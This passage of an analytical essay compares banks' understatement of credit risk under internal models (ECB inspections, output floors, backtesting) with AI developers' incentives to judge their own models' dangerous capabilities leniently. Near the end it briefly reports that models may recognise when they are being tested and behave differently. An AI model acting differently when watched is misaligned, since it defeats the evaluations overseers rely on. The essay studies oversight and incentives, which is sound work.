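A worried executive might have kept his shares because selling would alarm investors or invite a lawsuit. Executives had also received large sums from cash bonuses and share sales in earlier years, so part of their wealth was already safe. But so many of them probably wouldn't have kept nearly all their shares if they had expected a collapse. More likely, they misjudged the risk. They had a strong incentive to get it right, but recent data contained nothing like 2008.

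Some people in the bank may still have known more than the chief executive. He relies on estimates from employees below him, who usually have much less money in the bank's shares. If they understate the risks, they may mislead him too.

Shareholders have a similar problem with the chief executive. They bear the losses but have to pay someone to check what the managers tell them. Bisetti (2019), in *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*, studied what happened when a supervisor stopped doing some of this checking. In March 2006 the US Federal Reserve raised the threshold for filing detailed quarterly accounts from $150 million of assets to $500 million. Around 1,300 banking groups switched to a much shorter yearly form, and most of them dropped out of the comparisons the Fed used to spot troubled banks.

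Bisetti compared 108 listed groups just below the new threshold with 100 just above it, from 2004 to 2007. The market value of the smaller banks' equity fell by 7% relative to its book value, compared with the larger banks, whereas it should have risen if supervision were only a burden. The smaller banks' spending on outside professionals rose by 25%, mostly for help with internal controls. This spending rose more where the chairman of the board owned a large share of the bank, which suggests that a larger stake makes owners work harder to find out what is happening inside the bank.

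The extra spending looks too small to account for the whole fall in value. The smaller banks had been spending about $130,000 a quarter, so a 25% rise added roughly $130,000 a year. For a bank with $30 million of book equity, valued at the sample's average of 1.75 times book, a 7% loss is about $3.7 million. Even if the extra fees reduced the bank's value by ten times their yearly cost, they would explain only $1.3 million of that loss. Bisetti attributes the rest to managers who could now take more for themselves at the shareholders' expense. Shareholders apparently could not replace the Fed's scrutiny by paying for their own, although they had the same money at risk as before.

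These small banks did not use internal models to set their capital, but the problem is probably no easier for the shareholders of a large bank with more than a hundred risk models.

### Whether a larger stake makes reports more truthful

The New England study comes closest to testing this. Banks whose managers had less personal liability were slower to recognise their losses and made more fraudulent loans. In this case, banks whose managers had more to lose kept more truthful accounts and took less risk.

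Personal liability plausibly makes bank managers more honest, because a manager who will have to help cover a shortfall has a reason to admit a loss before the shortfall grows. A bank that hides a loss can keep borrowing, lending and paying dividends, which may increase the shortfall. A modern bank's shareholders have no similar reason to want a higher probability of default reported, since reporting a low one doesn't add to their loan losses. The New England result therefore supports using personal liability to get honest reports, but it is weaker evidence that shareholders' ordinary losses would have the same effect.

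Ordinary shareholdings may even make bankers less careful. Aldunate and colleagues cite several studies in which tying bankers' rewards more closely to the interests of limited-liability shareholders led to excessive risk and hidden losses. In the 2008 crisis, banks were slow to report bad news even though their shareholders and executives were losing heavily. Bischof, Laux and Leuz (2020) found that banks had disclosed little about their relevant exposures before the crisis and recognised loan losses later than markets expected. The study doesn't compare banks that had more to lose with banks that had less, so the delays might have been worse with less at stake.

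Bisetti's results also suggest that outside scrutiny affects reporting when the owners' stake does not change. After August 2007, the banks that the Fed had started watching less closely set aside less for bad loans than their circumstances seemed to justify, which made their profits look better. Their borrowing costs also rose more than those of banks above the threshold, which gave them more reason to make their results look good, but lighter supervision may have made this easier to do.

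The German banks with the most capital reported more risk than materialised. People who trust banks' estimates can cite this as evidence that banks are careful when their owners have a lot to lose. But these banks also had little to gain from saving capital, so they had little reason to understate risk. Separating the two explanations would require comparing banks with equally scarce capital whose managers had different amounts of their own wealth at risk. If the managers with more at risk reported higher probabilities of default for the same companies, that would be good evidence that the prospect of losses keeps reports honest.

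## Whether supervision and floors corrected the estimates

After the 2008 crisis, regulators inspected banks' models more closely, and they later limited how much a low risk estimate could reduce a bank's capital requirement. They did so without knowing whether costly capital or a small stake explained the low estimates. Inspections raised capital requirements at many large European banks, although part of the rise reflects doubt about the models rather than proven understatement. Limits work whatever the cause of a low estimate, but they also raise requirements for banks whose assets really are safe.

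### What European inspectors found

The European Central Bank (ECB) became the direct supervisor of the euro area's largest banks in November 2014. From 2016, ECB and national inspectors examined the models these banks used for credit and trading risk. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. The investigations covered nearly every trading model but only the most important credit models.

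Inspectors recorded more than 5,800 shortcomings and rated about 30% of them as severe. In models for households and small firms, 67% of investigations found at least one severe problem with probability of default (PD), and 95% of those that examined loss given default (LGD) found at least one there. Models for large companies and banks, which rarely default, did even worse. The ECB still concluded that banks could keep using their models, some with restrictions.

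Many of the mistakes in banks' estimates of the probability of default (PD) were simple. In one ECB example, a lender grows from 500 borrowers to 2,400 over seven years while its yearly default rate falls from 5% to 2.3%. The rules require the average of the seven yearly rates, which is 3.1%. Some banks instead divided total defaults by total borrowers across all the years, which gives 2.7% in this example because the later years have more borrowers and lower default rates. Other banks could not justify the years they had averaged over. In another ECB example, the average default rate is 1.6% for 2005 to 2017 but 0.8% for 2013 to 2017. Some banks also counted customers who had no loan or credit line and were therefore less likely to default.

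These mistakes all tend to lower the PD, but an analyst could make any of them without thinking about capital. For instance, the legal minimum was five years of data, so a bank that used the latest five might have believed it was complying. The ECB accepted that some shortcomings arose because national supervisors had read the rules differently or given unclear guidance.

The ECB ordered banks to fix their models, often within 12 to 18 months. Where it thought capital might be too low in the meantime, it imposed a temporary restriction, such as multiplying a bank's estimated default probabilities by a set factor. About three quarters of its 253 decisions contained at least one restriction. The restrictions and the model changes it approved during the review together raised the risk-weighted assets covered by the inspected models by 12%, or about €275 billion. The average bank's core capital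 ratio fell by 0.71 percentage points and the median bank's by 0.51.

For trading models, the ECB raised the usual multiplier of 3 on value-at-risk based on the number and severity of a bank's uncorrected shortcomings. The increase averaged 0.63. That would almost cancel the benefit of understating value-at-risk by 20%, since 3.63 times 80% of the true figure is 2.9 times the true figure. The increase also doesn't depend on losses exceeding the forecast, so it applies even when markets are calm.

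### Whether the increase proves earlier understatement

In *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021), Reuters described the €275 billion as the amount by which banks had been underreporting their risky assets. The ECB (2021) invited that reading when it announced that banks "held more risks than they previously estimated".

But the ECB (2021) explained in a newsletter that it had also restricted models where it had not found an underestimate but the appropriate level of capital "was highly uncertain". Large companies and banks often had too few defaults to estimate LGD reliably, so inspectors set a floor at the regulator's standard value, which was 45% for an ordinary unsecured loan. If a bank had estimated 35%, the floor raised its risk-weighted assets for that loan by 29%, even if 35% was correct.

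The total also leaves out errors that overstated risk. A restriction of the kind the ECB imposed can raise a bank's requirement but never lower it. Suppose ten banks should each report risk-weighted assets of €100 billion, but honest mistakes lead five to report €90 billion and five to report €110 billion. Their combined figure is correct. If a supervisor corrects only the low reports, the combined figure rises by 5%, even though the banks as a group had not understated risk.

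In *Severity over quantity. Drivers of supervisory capital add-ons in internal ratings-based models*, Beyer and Kund studied what determined the size of these corrections, using 267 inspections between 2014 and 2020 that had led to a restriction. A few very severe shortcomings explained most of the extra capital, and the number of shortcomings mattered little. The severe ones came disproportionately from how banks collected and handled their data.

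Beyer and Kund found larger corrections at banks with more spare capital, whereas strategic understatement should be worst at banks with little. They recognise that understating risk may itself have made these banks look better capitalised. They also found smaller corrections at banks with heavier loan losses, and suggest as one possible explanation that banks with more defaults have more data from which to estimate PDs. If so, many errors came from scarce data rather than scarce capital.

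Up to the end of 2020, the extra capital came to tens of billions of euros, while the ECB's fines for all kinds of misconduct came to €44.3 million. The extra capital does little to deter understatement, because a bank keeps what it gained before the correction. In the earlier invented example, a bank with scarce capital gained €1.6 million a year by understating its risk. If an inspector finds the error after five years and only restores the correct requirement, the bank keeps the €8 million it gained. Inspection shortens the time a bank can gain from understating its risk, but a bank that expects a correction and no fine still has a reason to do it.

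### A more distant supervisor

When the ECB took over the largest banks, smaller ones stayed with their national supervisors. Haselmann, Singla and Vig used this division in *Supranational Supervision* (2022) to test whether a change of supervisor changes banks' risk estimates. From 2008 to 2017, they followed 43 German banks with internal models, and 29 of these moved to the ECB while 14 stayed with the German authorities. Like the earlier German research, the study compares different banks' estimates for the same company.

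After the move to ECB supervision, risk weights at the affected banks rose by about 7 percentage points relative to the others, and PDs rose by 4.1%. Loss rates on the same loans did not change, so riskier loan terms don't explain the increase. At a PD of 0.38%, a 4.1% increase adds only about one percentage point to the risk weight, so most of the rise probably came from other inputs, such as LGDs.

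This is better evidence of earlier understatement than the ECB's €275 billion, because it includes a comparison with losses. Under national supervision, the larger banks reported risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower than the smaller banks did for the same company, yet their loss rates were 0.6 points higher. The gap in risk weights disappeared after the ECB took over. Behn and colleagues found that larger German banks reported higher PDs, which is slightly at odds with this result, though risk weights depend on more than PDs.

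Large banks might have raised their estimates after 2014 for reasons unrelated to their supervisor. To check this, Haselmann and colleagues compared banks of similar size and complexity whose supervisory teams differed. For example, a German bank with a subsidiary in France had French supervisors on its team, while one with a subsidiary in the United States had no American supervisors. Risk weights and estimated probabilities of default rose more at banks with a smaller share of German supervisors.

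National supervisors may have been lenient because they were close to the large banks, or because they feared stricter requirements would hurt the local economy. If they had been protecting the economy, they would probably have favoured banks in trouble. But banks with high and low losses reported similar figures for the same company, while large banks reported lower figures than small ones. This fits the cross-country finding that risk weights fell most where supervision was weak.

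ECB supervision seems to have raised the estimates overall but made them less informative about individual borrowers. For safer loans, the models of the large banks under the ECB became worse at predicting which borrowers would default, while those of the small banks that stayed under local supervision improved over time. The spread of PDs at the large banks shrank by 6%, which Haselmann and colleagues take as a sign that the ECB knew less about the banks and their borrowers than the local supervisor had. The large banks also cut lending to the same company by about 10% more than the small banks did, and much of the riskiest lending moved to the small banks. Companies that had relied on the large banks had lower sales and employment.

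### When supervisors prefer a flattering figure

A supervisor who sees that a capital ratio is too flattering may still decide to accept it. In October 2011, during the euro-area debt crisis, the European Banking Authority (EBA) told 61 banks to raise their core capital from 5% to 9% of risk-weighted assets by the following June. National authorities had to approve each bank's plan. Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2024), in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, examined how the banks got there, using the definition

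capital ratio = (book equity − regulatory adjustments) / risk-weighted assets

Regulatory adjustments are deductions from book equity for assets that would do little to absorb losses in a crisis. These include goodwill (the premium a bank paid when it bought another company) and deferred tax assets, many of which have value only if the bank earns profits later. Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of €100, book equity of €8 and deductions of €2. Its capital ratio is 6%. If it halves the deductions, the ratio rises to 7%, though its shareholders have put in no more money.

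Between 2010 and 2012, the average bank in the exercise raised its capital ratio by 2.02 percentage points. Smaller deductions from capital accounted for 0.80 points of the increase, lower risk-weighted assets for 0.61 and additional equity for only 0.60. Banks that began with less capital reduced their deductions more. The cost of insuring against default did not fall for banks in the exercise relative to banks outside it, so investors apparently did not think the higher ratios had made the banks safer.

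Some national authorities helped banks inflate their capital by underwriting securities that counted as capital, or by converting deferred tax assets into tax credits with a government guarantee. Banks inflated their capital more in countries where supervisors had more discretion and where lending looked likely to tighten. Gropp and colleagues found no evidence that large banks had captured their supervisors, but they had too few countries to establish what drove the leniency. Their study concerns capital, not risk estimates, so it can't show that the same authorities knowingly approved low PDs. It does make it more plausible that supervisors were tolerant, and it shows that banks could improve their capital ratios this way even if every PD were accurate.

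### Whether understatement has shrunk

Banks' estimates look much better in recent European data than in the German figures from the crisis. *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data*, an EBA staff paper by Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), compares PDs with defaults among small and medium-sized companies at 45 EU banks from 2017 to 2024. The average PD was about 1.5 times the default rate and exceeded it every year, whereas the PD on the German internal-ratings loans had been too low in all five years.

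An average can conceal optimistic banks, because one bank's caution doesn't protect another bank's depositors. At the bank a tenth of the way up the ranking, the PD was only about half the default rate. The researchers therefore tested every rating grade (a group of borrowers with similar PDs) at every bank. A grade fails if its default rate reaches

PD + 1.645 × √(PD × (1 − PD) / n)

where n is the number of borrowers. If the PD is correct and defaults are independent, this happens about 5% of the time. One grade in the data had 9,493 borrowers and a PD of 1.54%, so the threshold was about 1.75%. In the event 166 borrowers defaulted, just enough to fail.

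Grades that failed the test held 23.2% of the lending in 2017 and 26.0% in 2018. The share fell to 10.0% in 2021, rose to 17.2% in 2023 and was 12.1% in 2024. The grade with 9,493 borrowers accounted for 3.7 percentage points of the 2023 figure, because it held €29 billion of loans and a narrow failure counts the same as a large one.

However, defaults cluster in bad years, and one bad year tends to follow another, so accurate PDs fail the simpler test more than 5% of the time. When Casellina and colleagues allowed for this, the share of lending in failed grades over the whole period dropped from 16.7% to about 3%, which chance alone could produce. Raising the PDs of the failed grades until they passed would lower the banks' combined core capital ratio by 0.04 to 0.10 percentage points, although the simpler test implied a reduction of more than 3 points for one bank in one year.

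The researchers attribute the improvement to better data and larger safety margins in the PDs. Some of it may only reflect the change to a different reporting system after 2020. The period also contains no long recession, and governments supported many companies through the pandemic. The study covers loans to small companies, which are among the easiest to check, whereas German banks understated risk most on loans they reported as very safe. It also doesn't compare banks with more and less capital. It supports the view that general understatement on this kind of loan had become small by 2024, but it can't show what weakly capitalised banks would report in another crisis.

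### Limits on what a low estimate can save

Inspectors can correct a low estimate only if they find it, but a limit makes the estimate less profitable even if nobody notices it. Basel III kept model-based capital requirements, as Behn and colleagues note, but added measures to correct the most obvious problems with them. The Basel Committee agreed on the main limits on credit models in 2017.

Raising the minimum PD for companies from 0.03% to 0.05% makes little difference. The German loans that banks reported as safest already had an average PD of 0.06%, so the new minimum would have left most of the error uncorrected.

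The Committee also banned internal models for shares that banks hold as investments. For loans to other financial institutions and to companies with annual sales above €500 million, a bank may still estimate the PD but must use the regulator's LGD. This rule removes banks' own LGD estimates, on which American banks disagreed most, but leaves them in control of PDs, for which Plosser and Santos found the link with scarce capital.

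The Committee's leverage ratio required banks to hold capital of at least 3% of their total exposures, or €30 million on €1 billion of loans. This requirement would not have affected the understating bank in the earlier invented example, because that bank held €52 million.

The output floor is aimed more directly at such a bank. It sets risk-weighted assets at whichever is larger:

- the figure from the bank's models
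- 72.5% of the figure under the standardised approach

Suppose the €1 billion consists of loans to unrated companies, which have a standardised risk weight of 100%. The floor is then €725 million of risk-weighted assets, or €58 million of capital.

| Bank | Risk weight from its models | Capital without the floor | Capital with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports its true risk | 73% | €58.4 million | €58.4 million |
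| Has the same loans but understates | 65% | €52.0 million | €58.0 million |
| Has safe loans and reports honestly | 31.4% | €25.1 million | €58.0 million |

The second bank now saves €0.4 million of capital instead of €6.4 million. If equity costs it 25 percentage points more than debt, its gain falls from €1.6 million a year to €0.1 million. An expected penalty of €1 million did not deter it before, but is now more than enough to do so.

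The floor would have corrected only part of the German understatement. Banks needed €1.9 of capital per €100 lent on the loans they reported as safest, while actual defaults implied €6.1. A floor applied to those loans alone would have raised the requirement to €5.8. But the floor applies to a bank's total, so high risk weights on some loans can offset low ones on others. If all the unsecured loans in that study had belonged to one bank with no other assets, the floor would have raised its requirement from €45.6 billion to €58.2 billion. Actual defaults implied €80.3 billion, so the floor would have closed just over a third of the gap.

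### The cost to safe banks

The third bank in the table has done nothing wrong. Its borrowers have a true PD of 0.10%, but the floor more than doubles the capital it must hold. If equity costs 8 percentage points more than debt, the extra €32.9 million costs the bank €2.6 million a year, or 26 cents for every €100 lent. It has to charge its safe customers more, accept a lower profit, or lend to someone else.

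The bank also has a reason to choose riskier customers. It could replace all its loans with loans to companies that have a PD of 0.38%, collect more interest, and still need €58 million of capital. Critics made the same complaint about Basel I. As long as the floor determines its requirement, the bank can't save capital by understating risk or by measuring it better.

The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents large banks, made a related complaint about other parts of the rules in its response to EBA proposals on simpler alternatives to modelling. AFME (2026) warned that excessive conservatism could discourage banks from measuring risk in detail. It also objected to applying statistical tests designed for loans that default often to loans that rarely default, because the resulting estimates are very cautious. AFME has an interest in the outcome, since banks save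 money when requirements fall, but its reasoning also holds for a bank that estimates its risk honestly.

How much is lost depends on how good the models are. In *The Informational Content of Bank Risk Weights*, Bruno, Corielli and colleagues found no relation on average between banks' risk weights and the riskiness of their assets as investors saw it. They did find one after accounting for how banks used internal ratings, which suggests that models can add information. Korsgaard, however, compared risk weights with later loan losses and found that the cruder standardised weights predicted losses better than the models' weights did.

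Even at the floor, a bank with good models needs less capital than it would under the standardised approach. The third bank saves €22 million of the €80 million that approach would require. The case for limiting this saving is strongest for loans to large companies and banks, because defaults are too rare for a supervisor to tell a safe portfolio from an optimistic model, and weakest for mortgages and small-business loans, where thousands of outcomes each year can show whether an estimated probability of default is right.

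### The rules in late 2026

In the EU, the output floor began in 2025 at 50% of the standardised figure. It is 55% in 2026 and will rise to 60% in 2027, 65% in 2028, 70% in 2029 and 72.5% in 2030. At 55%, the €1 billion of loans in the example would need at least €44 million of capital, so the bank that claims a risk weight of 65% still keeps its whole saving.

The EU also weakened the floor for unrated companies until the end of 2032. In calculating its floor, a bank may give such a company a standardised weight of 65% instead of 100% if the bank's own PD for the company is at most 0.5%. Even at 72.5%, the floor in the example would then be €37.7 million, too low to affect the understating bank. A bank whose requirement does depend on the floor has a new reason to understate, because lowering a company's PD from 0.52% to 0.50% reduces the floor on that loan by more than a third.

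The UK's version starts on 1 January 2027, with a floor of 60% that rises to 72.5% in 2030. The United States has a stricter limit. Under a 2010 law known as the Collins amendment, the largest banks must meet the standardised requirement in full, so their models can raise their required capital but can't reduce it below that level. In 2023 US regulators proposed to abandon internal models for credit risk, then began revising the plan after banks objected.

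To speed up approval, the ECB announced in March 2026 that it would assess major changes to banks' internal models after the banks had begun using them, not before. The new procedure took effect on 1 October, as A&O Shearman's *ECB streamlines how it supervises banks' internal models* explains. The bank's own control staff must first confirm that the model complies with the rules. A change that raises risk weights can then take full effect quickly, but if a change lowers them, a temporary floor limits the capital the bank can save until ECB inspectors have examined the model on site.

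## What the bank evidence predicts for AI developers

Like a bank under the internal-ratings approach, an AI developer assesses the risk of its own product and is worse off if the assessment is high. If developers respond as banks did, they will be most lenient where a high assessment would hurt their business and outsiders can't easily check it. But they could understate risk more than banks did, or less. They have less reason to be careful because an AI catastrophe could do far more harm than a developer's owners can lose. They also have a reason to be more careful, because a developer that understates danger leaves out safeguards and so makes harm more likely, whereas a bank that reports a low probability of default (PD) has the same loans as before.

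### How developers assess their models

A safety framework lists the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for, sets thresholds for them, and commits the developer to certain measures if a model crosses one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas in which the company thinks AI could cause severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

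Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development, and must halt development until it has specified what those safeguards should be.

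OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests to find out what a determined attacker could do. It decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs the scores alongside all the other evidence and may ask for more, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. The group makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides under the oversight of a board committee. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

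Anthropic, which makes Claude, leaves even more to judgement. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer attaches a fixed list of safeguards to each future threshold. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't cause a catastrophe, and separately sets out what Anthropic plans to do. Anthropic's own experts write its risk assessments, and the chief executive and another senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether they are adequate.

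Anthropic can also change the thresholds, with its board's approval, whereas a bank can influence the inputs to the capital formula but can't rewrite the formula. Anthropic revised the threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, explaining that it had been hard to put into practice.

### What crossing a threshold costs

A developer whose model crosses a threshold may have to build filters that block dangerous requests, monitor users, limit some features to customers it trusts, and protect the model from theft, all of which takes time. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, it paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk*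 (2026) that its safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

Slower releases cost developers revenue because new models attract customers. Anthropic told prospective investors that its revenue depends on new models and that it has to keep releasing them to stay at the frontier, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026).

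The table compares a developer's position with that of a bank.

| | Bank lending under the internal-ratings approach | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Figure reported | A probability, such as a PD of 0.38% | A verdict on whether a model has crossed a threshold, often with a risk level in words |
| Cost of a high figure | More capital, rising gradually with the PD | Safeguards, restricted access and delay, mostly triggered at the threshold |
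| Who bears the loss | Shareholders up to what they invested, then depositors, their insurer or taxpayers | Owners up to the value of the company, then the victims |
| How soon error shows | Usually after several years of defaults | Perhaps within months for a capability, perhaps never for the chance of a catastrophe |
| Who checks | A supervisor with legal power to reject the model | Mainly the developer's own staff, sometimes outside testers |

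Risk levels stated in words are especially hard to check. In its *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe and pervasive tendency to pursue harmful goals that nobody has detected. Default rates can show that a bank's estimated default probability of 0.38% was too low, but it isn't clear what evidence would show that "very unlikely" should have been "unlikely".

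### Harm greater than the company is worth

In banking, limited liability passes part of a large loss to depositors or their insurer. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed the same problem for anyone who might cause more harm than they can pay for. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 as if it would cost $30,000, because he can't lose more than he has. Similarly, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on running it safely.

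Shavell's model shows how far such a company falls short. Suppose it spends x on precautions, the chance of an accident is p(x), and an accident does harm L. The total cost to society is x + p(x) × L, which is lowest when the last dollar of precautions prevents one dollar of expected harm. But a company with assets of y can lose only y, so it minimises x + p(x) × y and stops when

−p′(x) × y = 1

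The left side is what the last dollar of precautions saves the company. If the harm is ten times the company's assets, another dollar at that point would still prevent almost $10 of expected harm, but $9 of the benefit would go to other people.

An AI developer worth $1 trillion might have a new model with a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. Delaying the release to add safeguards would remove the danger and cost $5 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the delay is worthwhile for society. But the owners can lose at most the whole company, so their expected loss is at most $1 billion, and releasing the model now leaves them at least $4 billion better off. If the developer's safety framework requires a delay for any model that crosses a threshold, the owners have a reason to want this model judged to be below it.

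The owners would choose the delay only if they thought the chance of catastrophe was above 0.5%, while society would want it if the chance was above 0.05%. Their interests therefore conflict between 0.05% and 0.5%, and probabilities that small are the hardest to estimate.

A value of $1 trillion is realistic. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports estimates of $1.5 to $2 trillion for Anthropic before its planned share sale in November 2026. After a catastrophe, victims could probably recover much less, because the company's value would collapse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the money Anthropic had on hand at $131 billion.

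The judgment-proof problem is a reason to expect too little care about the very worst outcomes, but it largely disappears for smaller disasters. A developer worth $1 trillion could in principle pay for $200 billion of harm, which would still count as severe under OpenAI's definition. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether AI companies could pay damages of about $20 billion, an amount that insurers could mostly or fully cover.

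### No record to test against

A bank that sets its PDs too low eventually sees more defaults than it predicted. Suppose an AI developer believes that each release has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, but the true figure is 0.5%. The chance of getting through 100 releases without a catastrophe is 90% if the developer is right and 61% if it is wrong, so a clean record is only weak evidence that the developer is right. The developer would need about 600 releases without a catastrophe to rule out the higher figure at the usual 5% significance level.

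Rare failures also make penalties ineffective, as they do for banks. If a delay costs $5 billion and prevents a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, it is worthwhile for the owners only if a catastrophe would cost them at least $5 trillion, five times what the company is worth.

Capabilities are easier to check than the chance of a catastrophe, because outsiders can test a model before release and users may discover afterwards what it can do. But even a test done in good faith can miss something. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use it. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic disclosed this limitation to investors. An assessment that turns out to be too lenient therefore doesn't prove that a developer strategically understated risk, just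 as a low estimated probability of default didn't prove that a bank had.

### Borrowing from liability law and bank regulation

The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, applies the judgment-proof problem to AI. He argues that most of the expected harm comes from catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims. He proposes charging developers for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases. In the invented example, suppose the same carelessness also has a 5% chance of causing a minor accident. If a court would add $180 billion in punitive damages for that accident, the owners would face the missing $9 billion of expected harm, and the company could pay the award.

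*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) doubts that the threat would make developers much more careful, because juries would have to base the figure on an estimate, which they may get wrong, of how closely a minor accident was related to a catastrophe that never happened. Weil concedes in an online comment that developers might concentrate on preventing the minor accidents and do little about the catastrophic risk. That would be like a bank making its model pass the supervisor's test without making it accurate.

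Other legal scholars, including Matthew van der Merwe, see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on others.

Insurance is another possibility, but developers may not buy enough voluntarily. At a fair price, insurance against the full $10 trillion of harm would cost the company in the example $10 billion, and nine tenths of that would cover losses the owners would never have borne. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, therefore recommends making insurance compulsory, as with nuclear power. He expects insurers to monitor developers and model the risks themselves. According to Shavell, insurance makes people more careful only if the insurer can observe their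 precautions, and otherwise may make them less careful. No insurer could pay $10 trillion, so compulsory insurance would help mainly with smaller disasters.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) adapts six mechanisms from the Basel III bank rules to AI. One is the rule that banks hold extra capital when lending grows unusually fast. In the AI version, requirements would tighten when the leading developers' capabilities were rising quickly. The paper warns that fixed thresholds encourage developers to behave strategically around them, as bank regulators found with banks. It proposes how to regulate developers but doesn't test whether they behave like banks.

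### Why developers might be more honest than banks

In the invented example, the owners can lose only their company, but a real catastrophe could also kill them, their families and their staff. Wang and Soni report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Anyone who believes this has a much stronger personal reason to want accurate verdicts than a banker who might lose a bonus. The New England bankers who risked their households' wealth were more careful and more truthful than those who risked less.

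But a personal stake helps only if the people deciding think the danger is real, and bank executives with fortunes at risk failed to foresee the 2008 crisis. The stake also matters less if they expect a rival to create the same danger anyway. Suppose half the danger in the example would remain because of a rival's model. Delaying the release would then prevent only $5 billion of expected harm, no more than the delay costs. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, has argued that stopping while others continue could make the world less safe, according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026). He may be right, but if every developer reasons this way, none of them will stop.

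A developer also has a reputation to lose. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus, as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry. That gives each developer a reason to be careful, but a weaker one than if it alone would suffer for its mistakes. Its rivals would share the damage, and being careful wouldn't protect it from their mistakes.

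A developer that calls its model dangerous may also be advertising how powerful it is, whereas a bank doesn't impress investors by reporting that its borrowers are likely to default. Anthropic announced in its prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI research, based on what it expected from future models (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). The wish to advertise could push verdicts upwards, at least for skills that customers and investors want, such as programming and research. Few customers want help with biological weapons, so a high verdict there has less advertising value. A developer can also advertise a model's power through ordinary test scores, which don't oblige it to add any safeguards.

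### A line instead of a curve

Under the capital formula, any reduction in a PD lowers the capital a bank must hold, so banks could gain by slightly understating all their estimates. With a threshold, only a reduction that crosses it helps. If a developer scores its models for danger from 0 to 100 and has to delay any that reach 70, it gains nothing by lowering a score of 40 to 35. It could avoid a delay by lowering 72 to 69, but lowering 95 to 69 would be hard to justify to anyone who had seen the tests.

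One would therefore expect most verdicts to be accurate, but suspiciously many to fall just below the line. The closest parallel in banking is the jump in penalties when a trading model goes from four exceptions to five. A study that looked for average understatement among developers, as the German researchers did with banks, could miss the problem completely.

If 20 models were borderline and there were no bias, 15 or more would fall below the threshold by chance only about 2% of the time. But collecting 20 cases would take years, and someone other than the developer would have to decide which models were borderline. An excess below the threshold could also have an honest cause. A developer might keep a model under the threshold by removing dangerous material from its training data, which actually reduces the risk, as when a bank moves into safer loans.

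Much also depends on how a framework treats uncertainty. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model without stronger safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic later found that biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one, according to TuttoTech. After such a result, a developer that has to show its model is safe must add safeguards, while one that can wait for proof of danger can release the model without them and without misreporting anything.

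### Four predictions

The most direct prediction is that developers will judge their own models more leniently when crossing a threshold would impose a greater burden. German banks reported lower probabilities of default for the same company when those estimates determined their capital requirements. For a developer, the burden depends largely on whether it already has the safeguards. OpenAI expects to reuse many of them, so the first model to reach a threshold should require much more work than later ones. Developers are therefore likely to declare a model dangerous quite readily once they have the safeguards, but to require much stronger evidence before then. The prediction is wrong if they require the same evidence in both cases.

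Developers should therefore be franker about risk when their frameworks require less of them in response. When a model crosses its AI research threshold, Anthropic commits to delaying it only in certain circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a significant lead or when all its close competitors have strong safety measures. So its announcement that it had met this threshold is weak evidence that it would be equally frank about a threshold that required more of it. But frank reports protect people less if they trigger little action, and Colliard's idea of making capital depend less on banks' reports has the same drawback.

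Verdicts are also likely to be more lenient where they depend on judgement rather than measurement. In the US loan data, the link between scarce capital and low PDs was stronger for private companies, which outsiders find harder to judge. Anthropic's threshold for AI research leaves much to judgement. A model meets it if, among other things, AI is plausibly making progress twice as fast as it would otherwise be, and nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI. One could count how often a developer's experts overrule test scores that point to danger. Some overruling is healthy, because developers may set the warning scores low to avoid missing a danger. It would be more suspicious if experts overruled the scores mostly when crossing the threshold would be expensive.

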